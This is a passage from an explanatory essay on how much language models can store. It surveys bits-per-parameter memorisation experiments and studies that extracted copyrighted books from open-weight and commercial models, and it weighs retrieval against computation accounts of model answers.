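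Models sometimes recall a whole text. When two researchers replaced nearly every content word in the first stanza of "Jabberwocky" with BLANK, models still recognised the poem. With a less famous passage about American law, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the rule that federal law overrides state law but wrote about cigarettes where the original had medical devices. No model they tried recovered the passage's example of hearing-aid labels, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were reconstructing the text. The same model can evidently both recall and reconstruct, so no single account has to explain all its answers.

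The critic Salvaggio replied that such models transform text rather than write it, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). This fairly describes the Jabberwocky task, in which the user supplies the structure and the numbers. But transforming a new text is a computation on the input, so the reply does not support a pure retrieval account.

Lupyan's patterns are also looser than templates with open slots. A template for "X is north of Ali" should work equally well for any X. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events and directions. People got 64% right when the landmark was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. A small model, Gemma 4 12B, did poorly on much the same categories as people, with a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect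 match). Studdiford and Lupyan also found that some of the models' neurons responded to a problem's content and others to its structure. Disturbing the neurons' activity showed that the content-sensitive ones did more to make the models' answers resemble people's.

The study concludes that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average of 71%, and their answers were less like people's. The study is therefore better at explaining why some models make human-like mistakes than how the strongest models avoid them.

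### What counting could test

We can test a retrieval account by counting bits only if its supporters specify what the model stores and how much space each item takes. This is easy for a lookup table, which needs at least the number of inputs the model answers correctly times the bits in each answer. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 32 billion bits. The table for Priya's problem and its variants would need almost 300 times that much space. If such a model solved most of them, it could not be using that table.

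On the nearest-example account, a model only reads out stored answers, so it can give no more different answers than it has stored examples, however it measures similarity. Stamp problems are a poor test of this limit because they have only 1,799 possible answers. Reversing a list of 20 words would be a better test. If the words come from a vocabulary of 2,048, there are about 10⁶⁶ possible lists, each with a different correct answer. The account also predicts that the model will sometimes give the right answer to a similar problem instead of the one it was asked.

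The template account needs an estimate of how many templates there are and how large they are, and a prediction that the model will fail on problems that fit none of them. Chollet's millions of programs are not obviously too many to store. If ten million programs split 32 billion bits equally, each would get 3,200 bits, the space of about 400 characters of plain text. It is unclear whether that is enough for Shakespeare's style, though programs could share parts. Supporters would also have to limit what a template can contain. Otherwise the whole model could be called a single template with a slot for the prompt, and counting templates could not refute that.

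The fragment account is the hardest to test by comparing what a model would need to store with its storage capacity. A model that stored only the one-digit sums and the rules for carrying could add numbers of any length without coming near that capacity. To make the account falsifiable, its supporters would have to say which fragments and rules the model has, or how many steps it can combine, and then test the model on problems that need more.

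## How many bits a transformer can store

Comparing a lookup table with a model requires knowing how much the model can store. The number of possible parameter settings sets an upper limit for any kind of training. Experiments give much lower figures. Researchers train a model on data whose information content they know exactly, then work out how much of that information the model has kept.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, as are the ones in these experiments. A transformer has an embedding table, with one row of adjustable numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The length of a row is the model's width. The rows for the tokens in a text pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part processes each position separately. The numbers in the embedding table and the layers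 are all parameters.

### The counting ceiling

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. A parameter of b bits can take 2^b values, so P parameters have at most 2^(bP) joint settings. The same program runs the model for every setting, so two models of the same design that give different answers must have different settings.

A toy model with two parameters of one bit each has only four settings. Suppose it has to store the answers to three unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible lists of answers, so at least four of them match no setting, and no training method could make the model store those. The same reasoning works at any size. If a model must be able to store whichever of M lists turns out to be the right one, it needs at least M settings. This means that

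log₂ M ≤ bP

so the parameters can hold at most bP bits. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this ceiling is 128 billion bits at 16 bits each and 256 billion at 32.

The storage ceiling applies only to arbitrary information, meaning information that no shorter rule can generate. Real models cannot quite reach this ceiling because different parameter settings sometimes produce identical outputs. For instance, swapping two units in a feed-forward layer along with their connections changes the stored parameters but not the output.

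### Fewer parameters, longer numbers

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer with only about √N parameters can memorize a label for each of N input sequences, as long as the numbers that represent different tokens are not too close together. This does not mean that 16-bit parameters can exceed the ceiling described above. For a million sequences with yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires about a thousand parameters, which would hold only 16,000 bits at 16 bits each. A million arbitrary labels carry a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 1,000 bits on average.

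This is possible because the theorem's parameters get longer as N grows. Kajitsuka and Sato find that the number of bits each parameter needs is also about √N. In the example, each of the thousand parameters is about a thousand bits long, so together they take up about a million bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof builds a transformer that turns each input sequence into an identifying number, which a very deep, narrow network then converts into the label. One long parameter can store many labels in its binary digits, and the layers extract the digits needed.

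Kajitsuka and Sato point out that N yes-or-no labels have 2^N possible combinations, so no construction could use many fewer bits in total. Their construction uses fewer parameters without reducing the total number of bits. Real models cannot use it to exceed the limit, because each of their parameters has a fixed number of bits. A model with 16-bit parameters needs at least N/16 of them to store N arbitrary yes-or-no labels, so doubling the number of labels doubles this minimum.

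A network may not be able to use all the bits in its parameters. The perceptron, one of the earliest trainable networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Morris and colleagues cite the classical figure for its capacity, 2 bits per weight. A perceptron can typically learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about twice as many random examples as it has weights, even if each weight is a real number with endless digits.

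Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Next-token Prediction Capacity*, trace this line of research back to Thomas Cover's work in 1965. They study a harder task than storing labels, asking for how many contexts, or opening stretches of text, a transformer can give exactly the right probability to every possible next token. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each context requires V − 1 separate numbers for a vocabulary of V tokens. They prove that a transformer with P parameters can match about P / (V − 1) contexts, up to a constant factor. With 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 2,048, that is about 4 million contexts. A model that only had to name one token per context could handle far more. The number of items per parameter is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much information each item contains, and most of the experiments report bits instead.

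### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can learn about fictional people. They generated up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Sentence templates turned these details into short biographies, with sentences like "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." A model can't work out Anya's birthday from anything else it has learned, so it has to store the date.

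A birth city picked at random from 200 carries about 7.6 bits. For N people with names from a pool of N₀ candidates, and K attributes with D possible values each, the total is roughly

N log₂(N₀/N) + NK log₂ D

plus a smaller amount for the lists of possible values. The first term covers the names and the second covers the attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies from scratch, then used how accurately each model predicted the names and values to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. A model with 100 million parameters that has stored 220 million bits, for example, stores 2.2 bits per parameter.

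After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, compared with about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training text, in any wording, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages might include thousands of exposures to a famous fact and only a few to an obscure one.

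Next, Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of the trained models. Rounding them to 8 bits lost none of the stored knowledge, so the models were using about a quarter of the 8 bits available per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model that used 4-bit parameters throughout training might learn to store more, so 0.7 bits is not necessarily the limit for 4-bit parameters.

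Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. In tests, models with 32 experts used just 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models stored only about 1.3 times as much per parameter. An estimate of storage capacity should therefore count all of a model's parameters, including those inactive for a given token.

Less useful text can take up capacity that a model could otherwise use to store facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage raised this to about half. A model trained on ordinary web text may therefore store much less knowledge than its capacity would allow.

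Allen-Zhu and Li stress that this knowledge "isn't word-by-word memorization". With some further training, a model could answer a direct question about Anya's birthday or a question about which of two people was born first. The model still has to recall the birthday, but a single stored birthday can help answer many questions, which takes much less space than a lookup table with a separate entry for each question.

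Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, ran similar experiments with real facts from a commercial table of 10 million company records. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with at least 95% accuracy, and found that capacity grew in proportion to the model's size. A straight line fitted to the capacities of models with up to 38 million parameters outside the embedding table correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

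In those experiments, models could hardly memorize any facts accurately with fewer than 35 passes through the data, and capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes. Lu and colleagues also trained models on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that learning all of it in 100 passes would take about 1 trillion parameters outside the embedding table, or roughly 67 per fact.

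They then tested whether models save space when one fact follows from another. For example, a company's record names its legal representative, so it also shows which company that person represents. The models learned these two directions no more efficiently than two sets of unrelated facts. They also saved no space on the difference between two companies' longitudes, which they could have calculated from the longitudes. The models did save space on closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type. In most of these tests, the models stored facts separately even where a rule would have taken less space.

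### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on varying numbers of random 64-token strings, which had no names or grammar. Each string contained 704 bits of information. A model stored almost everything when there were few strings, but the total it stored levelled off as the number grew. This limit was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

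At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store at most about 3.6 million bits, or 5,100 strings. It can store 1,000 strings almost perfectly. When trained on 50,000, it still stores only about 3.6 million bits, a tenth of what the strings contain. Morris and colleagues repeated the test with other vocabularies and string lengths, and capacity still depended on parameter count in the same way.

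Models with 16-bit parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83. Doubling the number of bits available in each parameter therefore increased storage by only 9%. Most of the extra bits may help the calculations run smoothly, but the models did not use them to store strings.

The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 under a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?* That version keeps the estimate of approximately 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2025 version gives one capacity as 23.9 MB, which would normally mean megabytes, but its table of results lists about 25 million bits, so the unit must be megabits, which are an eighth of the size.

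In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) reproduced the result. They first trained a small model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained all its parameters further on the same kind of random strings. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last figure is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found for 32-bit parameters, though the amount stored was still rising by a few percent with each doubling of training time.

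### Real text

Memorization is harder to measure on ordinary text, because a model can compress a sentence either by storing it or by using general patterns of the language. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish the information a model holds about its training set, which they call unintended memorization, from information about the process that produced the text, which they call generalization. To separate the two, they compare how well the model and a stronger reference model compress the same passage, and count only the model's additional savings as memorization.

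The models memorized small training sets. Once a set contained more information than a model could hold, unintended memorization began to fall and the model began to predict new text better. The 2025 abstract calls this turning point "grokking", a term for a model's sudden switch from memorizing its training examples to handling new ones, but the 2026 abstract does not use the term.

We would expect this fall in memorization if a model stores whole passages only while it has room for them. After that, it does better to store what many passages have in common. The measurement does not show what that is. It could be rules of grammar, templates or short fragments, and a model that switched from whole passages to fragments would produce the same fall.

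A model can also learn a skill without filling its capacity. Tan and colleagues added 2.2 million parameters to a language model and trained them on 2,000 sums of three-digit numbers. The model's accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%, but the added parameters held only about 193 bits of information specific to the training sums, whose answers contain roughly 20,000 bits. When they instead let the model try answers and rewarded the correct ones, it reached 94% and stored only about 57 such bits. In both cases, most of what the model learned applied to sums in general. This is a modest example because the model could already do most of the sums before this training.

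### A logarithm that respects the limit

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, which seems to contradict all these experiments. If storage really grew exponentially with model size, the capacity argument would be seriously weakened, because a moderately larger model could hold an enormously larger table.

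Basareh and colleagues used facts with three parts, such as (Paris, capital_of, France). Given the first two parts, the model had to produce the third. To prevent it from relying on patterns, they made up the entities and picked each answer at random. Each entity had three facts, and the largest set had 16,640 entities and 49,920 facts. For each set, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn to recall every fact correctly. They tuned the training thoroughly and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

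The width needed was about 2.76 ln(N + 81) − 10.1, where N is the number of facts and ln is the natural logarithm. A thousandfold increase in the number of facts made the model less than six times as wide:

| Facts | Width needed | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter, layers only | Bits per parameter, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
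| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The figure of 151.6 bits per parameter cannot be a storage rate. The largest set contains about 700,000 bits, but the 4,617 parameters in the layers could hold only 148,000, even at 32 bits each. The rest has to be in the embedding table, which gains a row for each new entity because every entity in this experiment is its own token. For the largest set, the table has more than 300,000 parameters. When Basareh and colleagues included the table's parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all six sets with 1,560 facts or more.

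A fixed number of bits per parameter also explains why row width grows with the logarithm of the number of entities. With 16,640 entities, naming one takes about 14 bits, so storing an entity's three facts takes about 42. Each entity's row in the table has 19 parameters, or about 2.2 bits per parameter. If the number of entities doubles, each answer takes one more bit, so each entity has three more bits to store. At 2.2 bits per parameter, every row must grow by about 1.4 parameters. The widths that Basareh and colleagues measured grew by 1.3 and 1.7 over the last two doublings. Each doubling lengthens the rows slightly and doubles their number, so the total number of parameters grows about as fast as the total number of bits.

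Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while making the vocabulary 48 times smaller, by using fewer entities with more facts about each. This left fewer rows to store the facts, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. The whole model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with the largest vocabulary and 1.8 with the smallest, when about three-quarters of its parameters were in the layers. Adding layers gives a similar result. At a width of 8, one layer could memorize 730 facts and sixteen layers could memorize 4,850, which are both about 2 bits per parameter for the whole model.

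They suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier studies estimated. Their own count for the whole model gives this little support, because it is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter. Commercial models also have fixed vocabularies and do not gain an embedding row for each new person or place, so they could not reproduce the logarithmic scaling by growing only slightly wider.

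The study's results on patterned facts matter more for the question of retrieval. In one kind of data, every fact also held in reverse, as with siblings. In another, a third of the facts each followed from two others, as you can work out who someone's grandmother is from facts about parents. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed the same width for patterned facts as for random ones. They then tuned more thoroughly, including settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. With that tuning, the models could be narrower for patterned facts than for random ones once there were 360 or more facts.

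This may help explain why the models of Lu and colleagues gained nothing from learning facts in both directions, although the two studies also used different data and models. It also suggests that the same architecture can either store related facts one by one or use the pattern that connects them, depending on how it was trained. So evidence that one model stores its facts separately is only weak evidence that another model with the same architecture does.

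### Why the figures differ

The main results, with the parameters that each one counts, are:

| Study | What the model stored | Training | Parameters counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 exposures | All | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 exposures | All | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit parameters | 1 million steps | All | 3.51 |
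| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit parameters | 1 million steps | All | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | 256,000 steps | All | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | 256,000 steps | Small added sets | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, 1,560 or more | Up to 40,000 exposures | All | 2.04–2.19 |

Part of the difference comes from the task. With random strings, the model predicts 64 tokens in a fixed order, and the measurement counts every improvement in its probabilities, however small. With the biographies, the model has to connect a name with six details that appear in changing orders and wordings. Basareh and colleagues require a model to get every fact right, so one wrong answer means it fails.

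Other kinds of data give even lower figures. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits per parameter for a model that memorized random time series and 1.0 for one that memorized labels for artificial images. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a small study of when models begin to generalize, found about 0.78 using random labels. The number of bits a parameter stores depends on what the network does with it.

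Longer training also increases how much a model stores. Ten times as many exposures doubled the measured capacity in the biography experiments, and the capacity of Tan and colleagues' model rose 30% between 16,000 and 256,000 steps. They also inserted random eight-digit codes, worth 26.4 bits each, into other training data. After three passes through the data, a model had stored only 4.5 bits of a code that appeared once, compared with 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

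*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers learned random sequences after fewer presentations, and that some could memorize a new sequence after seeing it once. Training on random sequences also made later ones quicker to learn. A very large model may therefore need fewer than the 1,000 exposures that small models needed for the biographies.

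Tuning can change how storage appears to grow. With limited tuning, Basareh and colleagues found that the width needed to store N facts grew roughly as N^0.75. At that rate, storing a thousand times as many facts would need a model about 180 times as wide, compared with less than six times as wide under full tuning. Researchers who tune small models well and large ones badly could easily mistake poor training for a storage limit.

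The figure also depends on which parameters researchers count and where those parameters are in the network. Tan and colleagues were mainly interested in adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model and train while leaving the rest unchanged. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers and 2.03 in the attention layers. The studies changed several of these factors at once, so they do not show how much each contributes to the gap between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

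### Measured values as lower bounds

Training adjusts parameters step by step and may never find the setting that stores the most. Morris and colleagues therefore say that they can only measure a lower bound on capacity, and Tan and colleagues say the same of their results. Finding that one model has stored 3.6 bits per parameter does not rule out that another model with equally many parameters could store 5.

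A measurement can understate how much an adapter is able to store. In one test, Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a model with random, untrained parameters, and the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The untrained model's outputs were so flat that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When they added a single adjustable number that scaled the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

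A result from Basareh and colleagues may also point to higher capacities. They repeated part of their experiment with the newer OLMo-3 architecture, which memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of 14.3. They do not report OLMo-3's bits per parameter, but the figure would be about 5.3 if the model shares one embedding table between input and output, or about 2.7 if it uses two separate tables.

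The capacity argument needs an upper bound on storage because it depends on a table being too large to fit in the model. Its supporters can argue that the relevant limit is what training achieves in practice, since the models they have in mind were also trained step by step. That is reasonable if the experiments resemble the training of large commercial models. But most of the capacity experiments used models with far fewer than a billion parameters, and the measured capacity rose with longer training and better tuning, so four bits per parameter is a sensible estimate but not a proven maximum.

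A cautious version of the argument should therefore also use the counting ceiling, which makes no assumptions about training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the table for Priya's stamp problem and its variants is 70 times the ceiling if the parameters are 16-bit and 35 times the ceiling if they are 32-bit, so the table does not fit at either precision, however the model was trained.

Rounding a model's parameters can lower the upper limit on how much information it could be storing. If a copy with 8-bit parameters answers the same questions correctly, then 8 bits per parameter are enough to produce those answers, even if the original uses 32. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a table of those answers could then take up at most 64 billion bits. The rounded copy must be tested on those same questions, because rounding might preserve some abilities and damage others.

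As with Shieber's conversations, the choice of limit makes little difference to a table that grows exponentially with input length. Raising the limit from 4 to 32 bits per parameter lets the table cover inputs only three bits longer. The choice matters much more for a collection only a few times larger than the measured capacity, as a model's training text can be.

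## Whether the training text fits in the model

A model that stored its entire training text could answer a question by finding the right passage, as long as the text contained the answer. The text fits if the parameters can store at least as many bits as it contains after compression.

### Eight billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens, the figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Published losses for large models on ordinary text are about 2 to 3 bits per token, so the training text compresses to between 3 × 10¹³ and 4.5 × 10¹³ bits, and the model can store at most about a thousandth of it.

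A loss measures how well one compressor does, and a better one might need fewer bits. Web text also contains many copies of the same pages, which a model would need to store only once. But these savings would have to shrink the text another thousandfold for it to fit, and new prose does not compress nearly that well. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books published after its training. After they removed quotations from older works, even the most predictable 50-token passages had probabilities of only about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, which is at least 1.4 bits per token.

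The estimate of a thousandth is also too high in that it doesn't count the capacity used by general language skill. Compressing text to 2 bits per token requires a good language model, and that skill has to share the model's parameters with any stored text.

The training text also exceeds the counting ceiling. At 16 bits per parameter, the model can store at most 16 gigabytes, about 1/230 of the text's size at 2 bits per token.

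Morris and colleagues put the size of the text on disk at around 7 terabytes, which looks too low. That is 3.7 bits per token, enough to distinguish only 13 different tokens, so it could only be the size of a compressed file. The plain-text size can be estimated from a typical novel. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the length of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* as about 77,000 words, or a little over 100,000 tokens. At five letters and a space per word, a token averages about 4.5 characters, so 15 trillion tokens take up about 68 terabytes. That is 19,000 times the model's 3.6 gigabytes, but the compressed size is a fairer comparison.

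### A model 200 times larger

The share of the text that fits is

c / (r × h)

where c is the number of bits each parameter stores, r is the number of training tokens per parameter, and h is the number of bits per token after compression. Llama 3 8B has an unusually high r because Meta trained a small model on a great deal of text. Larger models can have far fewer tokens per parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its open-weight model V4-Pro, and DeepSeek reports pre-training it on more than 32 trillion tokens. With h at 2 bits, the two models compare as follows:

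| Model | Tokens per parameter | Share that fits at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share that fits at 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 20 | 9% | 40% |

At 3 bits per token, all four shares are a third lower.

The text still does not fit in V4-Pro, but the margin is much smaller. At 16 bits per parameter, counting bits would not rule out storing the whole text if it compressed to 0.8 bits per token. But according to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the expert weights, which are most of the model's parameters, are kept at 4 bits each, which lowers the maximum to a little over 10% of the text. The 9% in the table is probably also too high, because it assumes that 4-bit parameters store 3.6 bits of text each, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models used only about a quarter of the bits in 8-bit parameters.

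### Room for a library

Even a thousandth of 15 trillion tokens is a lot of text. At 2 to 3 bits per token, the Harry Potter novel compresses to 26 to 39 kilobytes. If they stored nothing else, Llama 3 8B would have room for roughly 94,000 to 140,000 books of that length, and V4-Pro for 19 to 28 million. Both models therefore have enough capacity to store many books word for word, and researchers have looked for books stored this way.

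The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a book and checks whether it continues with the next 50, about 37 words. Shorter matches are unreliable evidence of memorization because a good model can guess them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. It correctly continued 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data for 10 tokens, but also about 1.8% of comparable passages from later entries. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

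### Books recovered from open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly, and counted the passage as recovered if this was at least 0.1%. A recovered passage takes at most about 10 bits to encode, whereas the easiest passages in books the models had not seen took about 70, so at least 60 bits must come from the weights.

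By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had stored 96% of the Harry Potter novel and essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had stored 49% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Most models had stored little or nothing of most of the books. As a check, the researchers ran the test on books from 2025, which the Llama models could not have seen. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to 0.1%.

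They also had Llama 3.1 70B write out the whole Harry Potter novel, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". The researchers inserted the chapter headings, but every later prompt otherwise consisted of the model's own output. The result scored 0.992 when compared with the 304-page book, where 1 is a perfect match. The opening and the headings contain at most a few hundred bits of information and the book contains at least 200,000, so nearly all of the book must have been in the weights. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) similarly used a Llama 3 70B model to rebuild *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens.

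A model can also store only part of the information in a passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues replaced the 0.1% threshold with the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in a newer book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but they estimated that it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage just above the new threshold still takes at least 70 bits to specify, so the model has stored some information about it but far less than its exact wording. The 68.5% figure is good evidence that the book left traces in the weights, but it is too high as an estimate of how much of the book the model could recite.

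### Books recovered from commercial models

Commercial developers do not publish the weights, so outsiders can only examine what the models write. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book, and divided the total by the book's length. For the Harry Potter novel they recovered:

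| Model | Share of the book | Longest block, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

They also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and none of the models produced any of a novel published in July 2025. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them by how much they store. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so we don't know how much of the rest it has stored.

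*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger claim, reporting the recovery of up to 85–90% of copyrighted books from versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Cooper, a co-author of the three studies above that use stricter tests, objects that this figure counts any match of five words or more, pooled over a hundred attempts at each passage. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could supply names and phrases. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single attempt matched more than 20 words in a row. These objections are convincing, and the 85–90% figure is not a usable estimate of how much text the models store. Cooper does accept the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

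### Why repeated text stays

Most of the recovered books are famous. Ma and colleagues found that more popular books were easier to recover, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. Rates for text in general are low. Llama 3.1 70B had stored only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6% of Python functions from its training data almost exactly, but a reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were completed by OLMo and not by the reference model.

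The training objective helps to explain this pattern. Pre-training reduces the total number of bits needed to encode the training text. A stored novel takes up around 200,000 bits of capacity however often it appears, but storing it saves up to 200,000 bits per appearance, or up to 200 million if it appears a thousand times. A general pattern of English that saves a hundredth of a bit on each of 15 trillion tokens saves 150 billion bits. A model with limited capacity therefore gains most from general patterns and heavily repeated text, and least from passages that appear once. Training pushes in this direction because each copy of a passage adjusts the parameters towards the same words, though it does not work out the best use of the capacity.

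Experiments that control repetition mostly find that models recall text better when they have seen it more often. Tan and colleagues' model stored random codes far better after sixteen appearances than after one. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models learned to complete invented documents word for word after repeated training on them, but almost never did so for similar documents held out of training. *Position* (2025), a review of privacy risks, concludes that exact recovery usually requires repetition and that text seen fewer than four times is seldom at risk.

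Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from web text and trained small models on increasing amounts of it. With enough text, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so good prediction was enough to explain the remaining matches. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that near-copies of the "unseen" passages may have remained in the training data, which would hide some memorization. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows how hard this is to settle. It removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages from the training data, but a model trained on the rest still completed a significant share of the passages. The continuations were only 25 tokens long, so either near-copies or good guessing could plausibly explain this result.

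The number of copies is also a poor guide to individual cases. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared how often texts from the same book occurred in the training data with how well four models predicted them. The number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation, although rounding the larger models' parameters may have blurred the results. Training choices also affect recall. According to *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss model Apertus showed no verbatim recall even of texts that occurred 128 times in its training data. Its developers had left selected tokens out of the loss, so the model never learned to predict an unbroken passage.

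Model size also makes a large difference. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports extraction rates for *The Great Gatsby* of 1.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 20.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But models of similar size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B had stored 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for an early DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters.

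### Questions the text does not answer

These models cannot store their whole training text word for word, but they are known to store selected parts of it. Neither fact explains how a model answers a question whose answer is not in the text. Priya's stamp problem has 810 billion versions, which at about 20 tokens each would fill 16 trillion tokens. That is more than the entire training text of Llama 3 8B, so the text must lack some of the versions, and in practice it will lack nearly all of them. Even a perfect copy of the text would not contain the answers to the missing versions. A model that solves them must use the numbers in the question, and its ability to recite a novel is not evidence of how it uses them.

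## How many inputs a model answers correctly

A model that solves versions of Priya's stamp problem that nobody wrote down gives more correct answers than its training text contains. To compare those answers with the model's storage capacity, we need to know how many there are. A task's input space is the set of all inputs the task allows, and a model's success set is the part of that space it answers correctly. When the input space is too large to test in full, we can estimate the size of the success set from a random sample of inputs.

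### Estimating the success set from a sample

Multiplying a model's accuracy on a uniform random sample by the size of the input space gives an estimate of how many inputs it answers correctly. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) used this method to test small models on multiplication without letting them write out their working. It tested all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but only 3,000 of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, got 26.5% of the three-digit sample right, which implies that it can correctly multiply about 215,000 of the three-digit pairs, or roughly 202,000 to 227,000 allowing for sampling error.

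Each product takes at most 20 bits, so a lookup table for this success set would need about 4 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 7 billion bits, so the capacity argument can't rule out that it retrieves every correct product from memory.

A model that makes no errors in a sample may still have a true accuracy below 100%. A model with accuracy a gets n random inputs right in a row with probability aⁿ. For a = 0.99 and n = 300 this is 4.9%, so 300 correct answers out of 300 support an accuracy of at least about 99% at 95% confidence, while 20 out of 20 support only at least 86%. The lower figure makes little difference to the capacity argument, because a table for 86% of the inputs is only about an eighth smaller than one for 99%.

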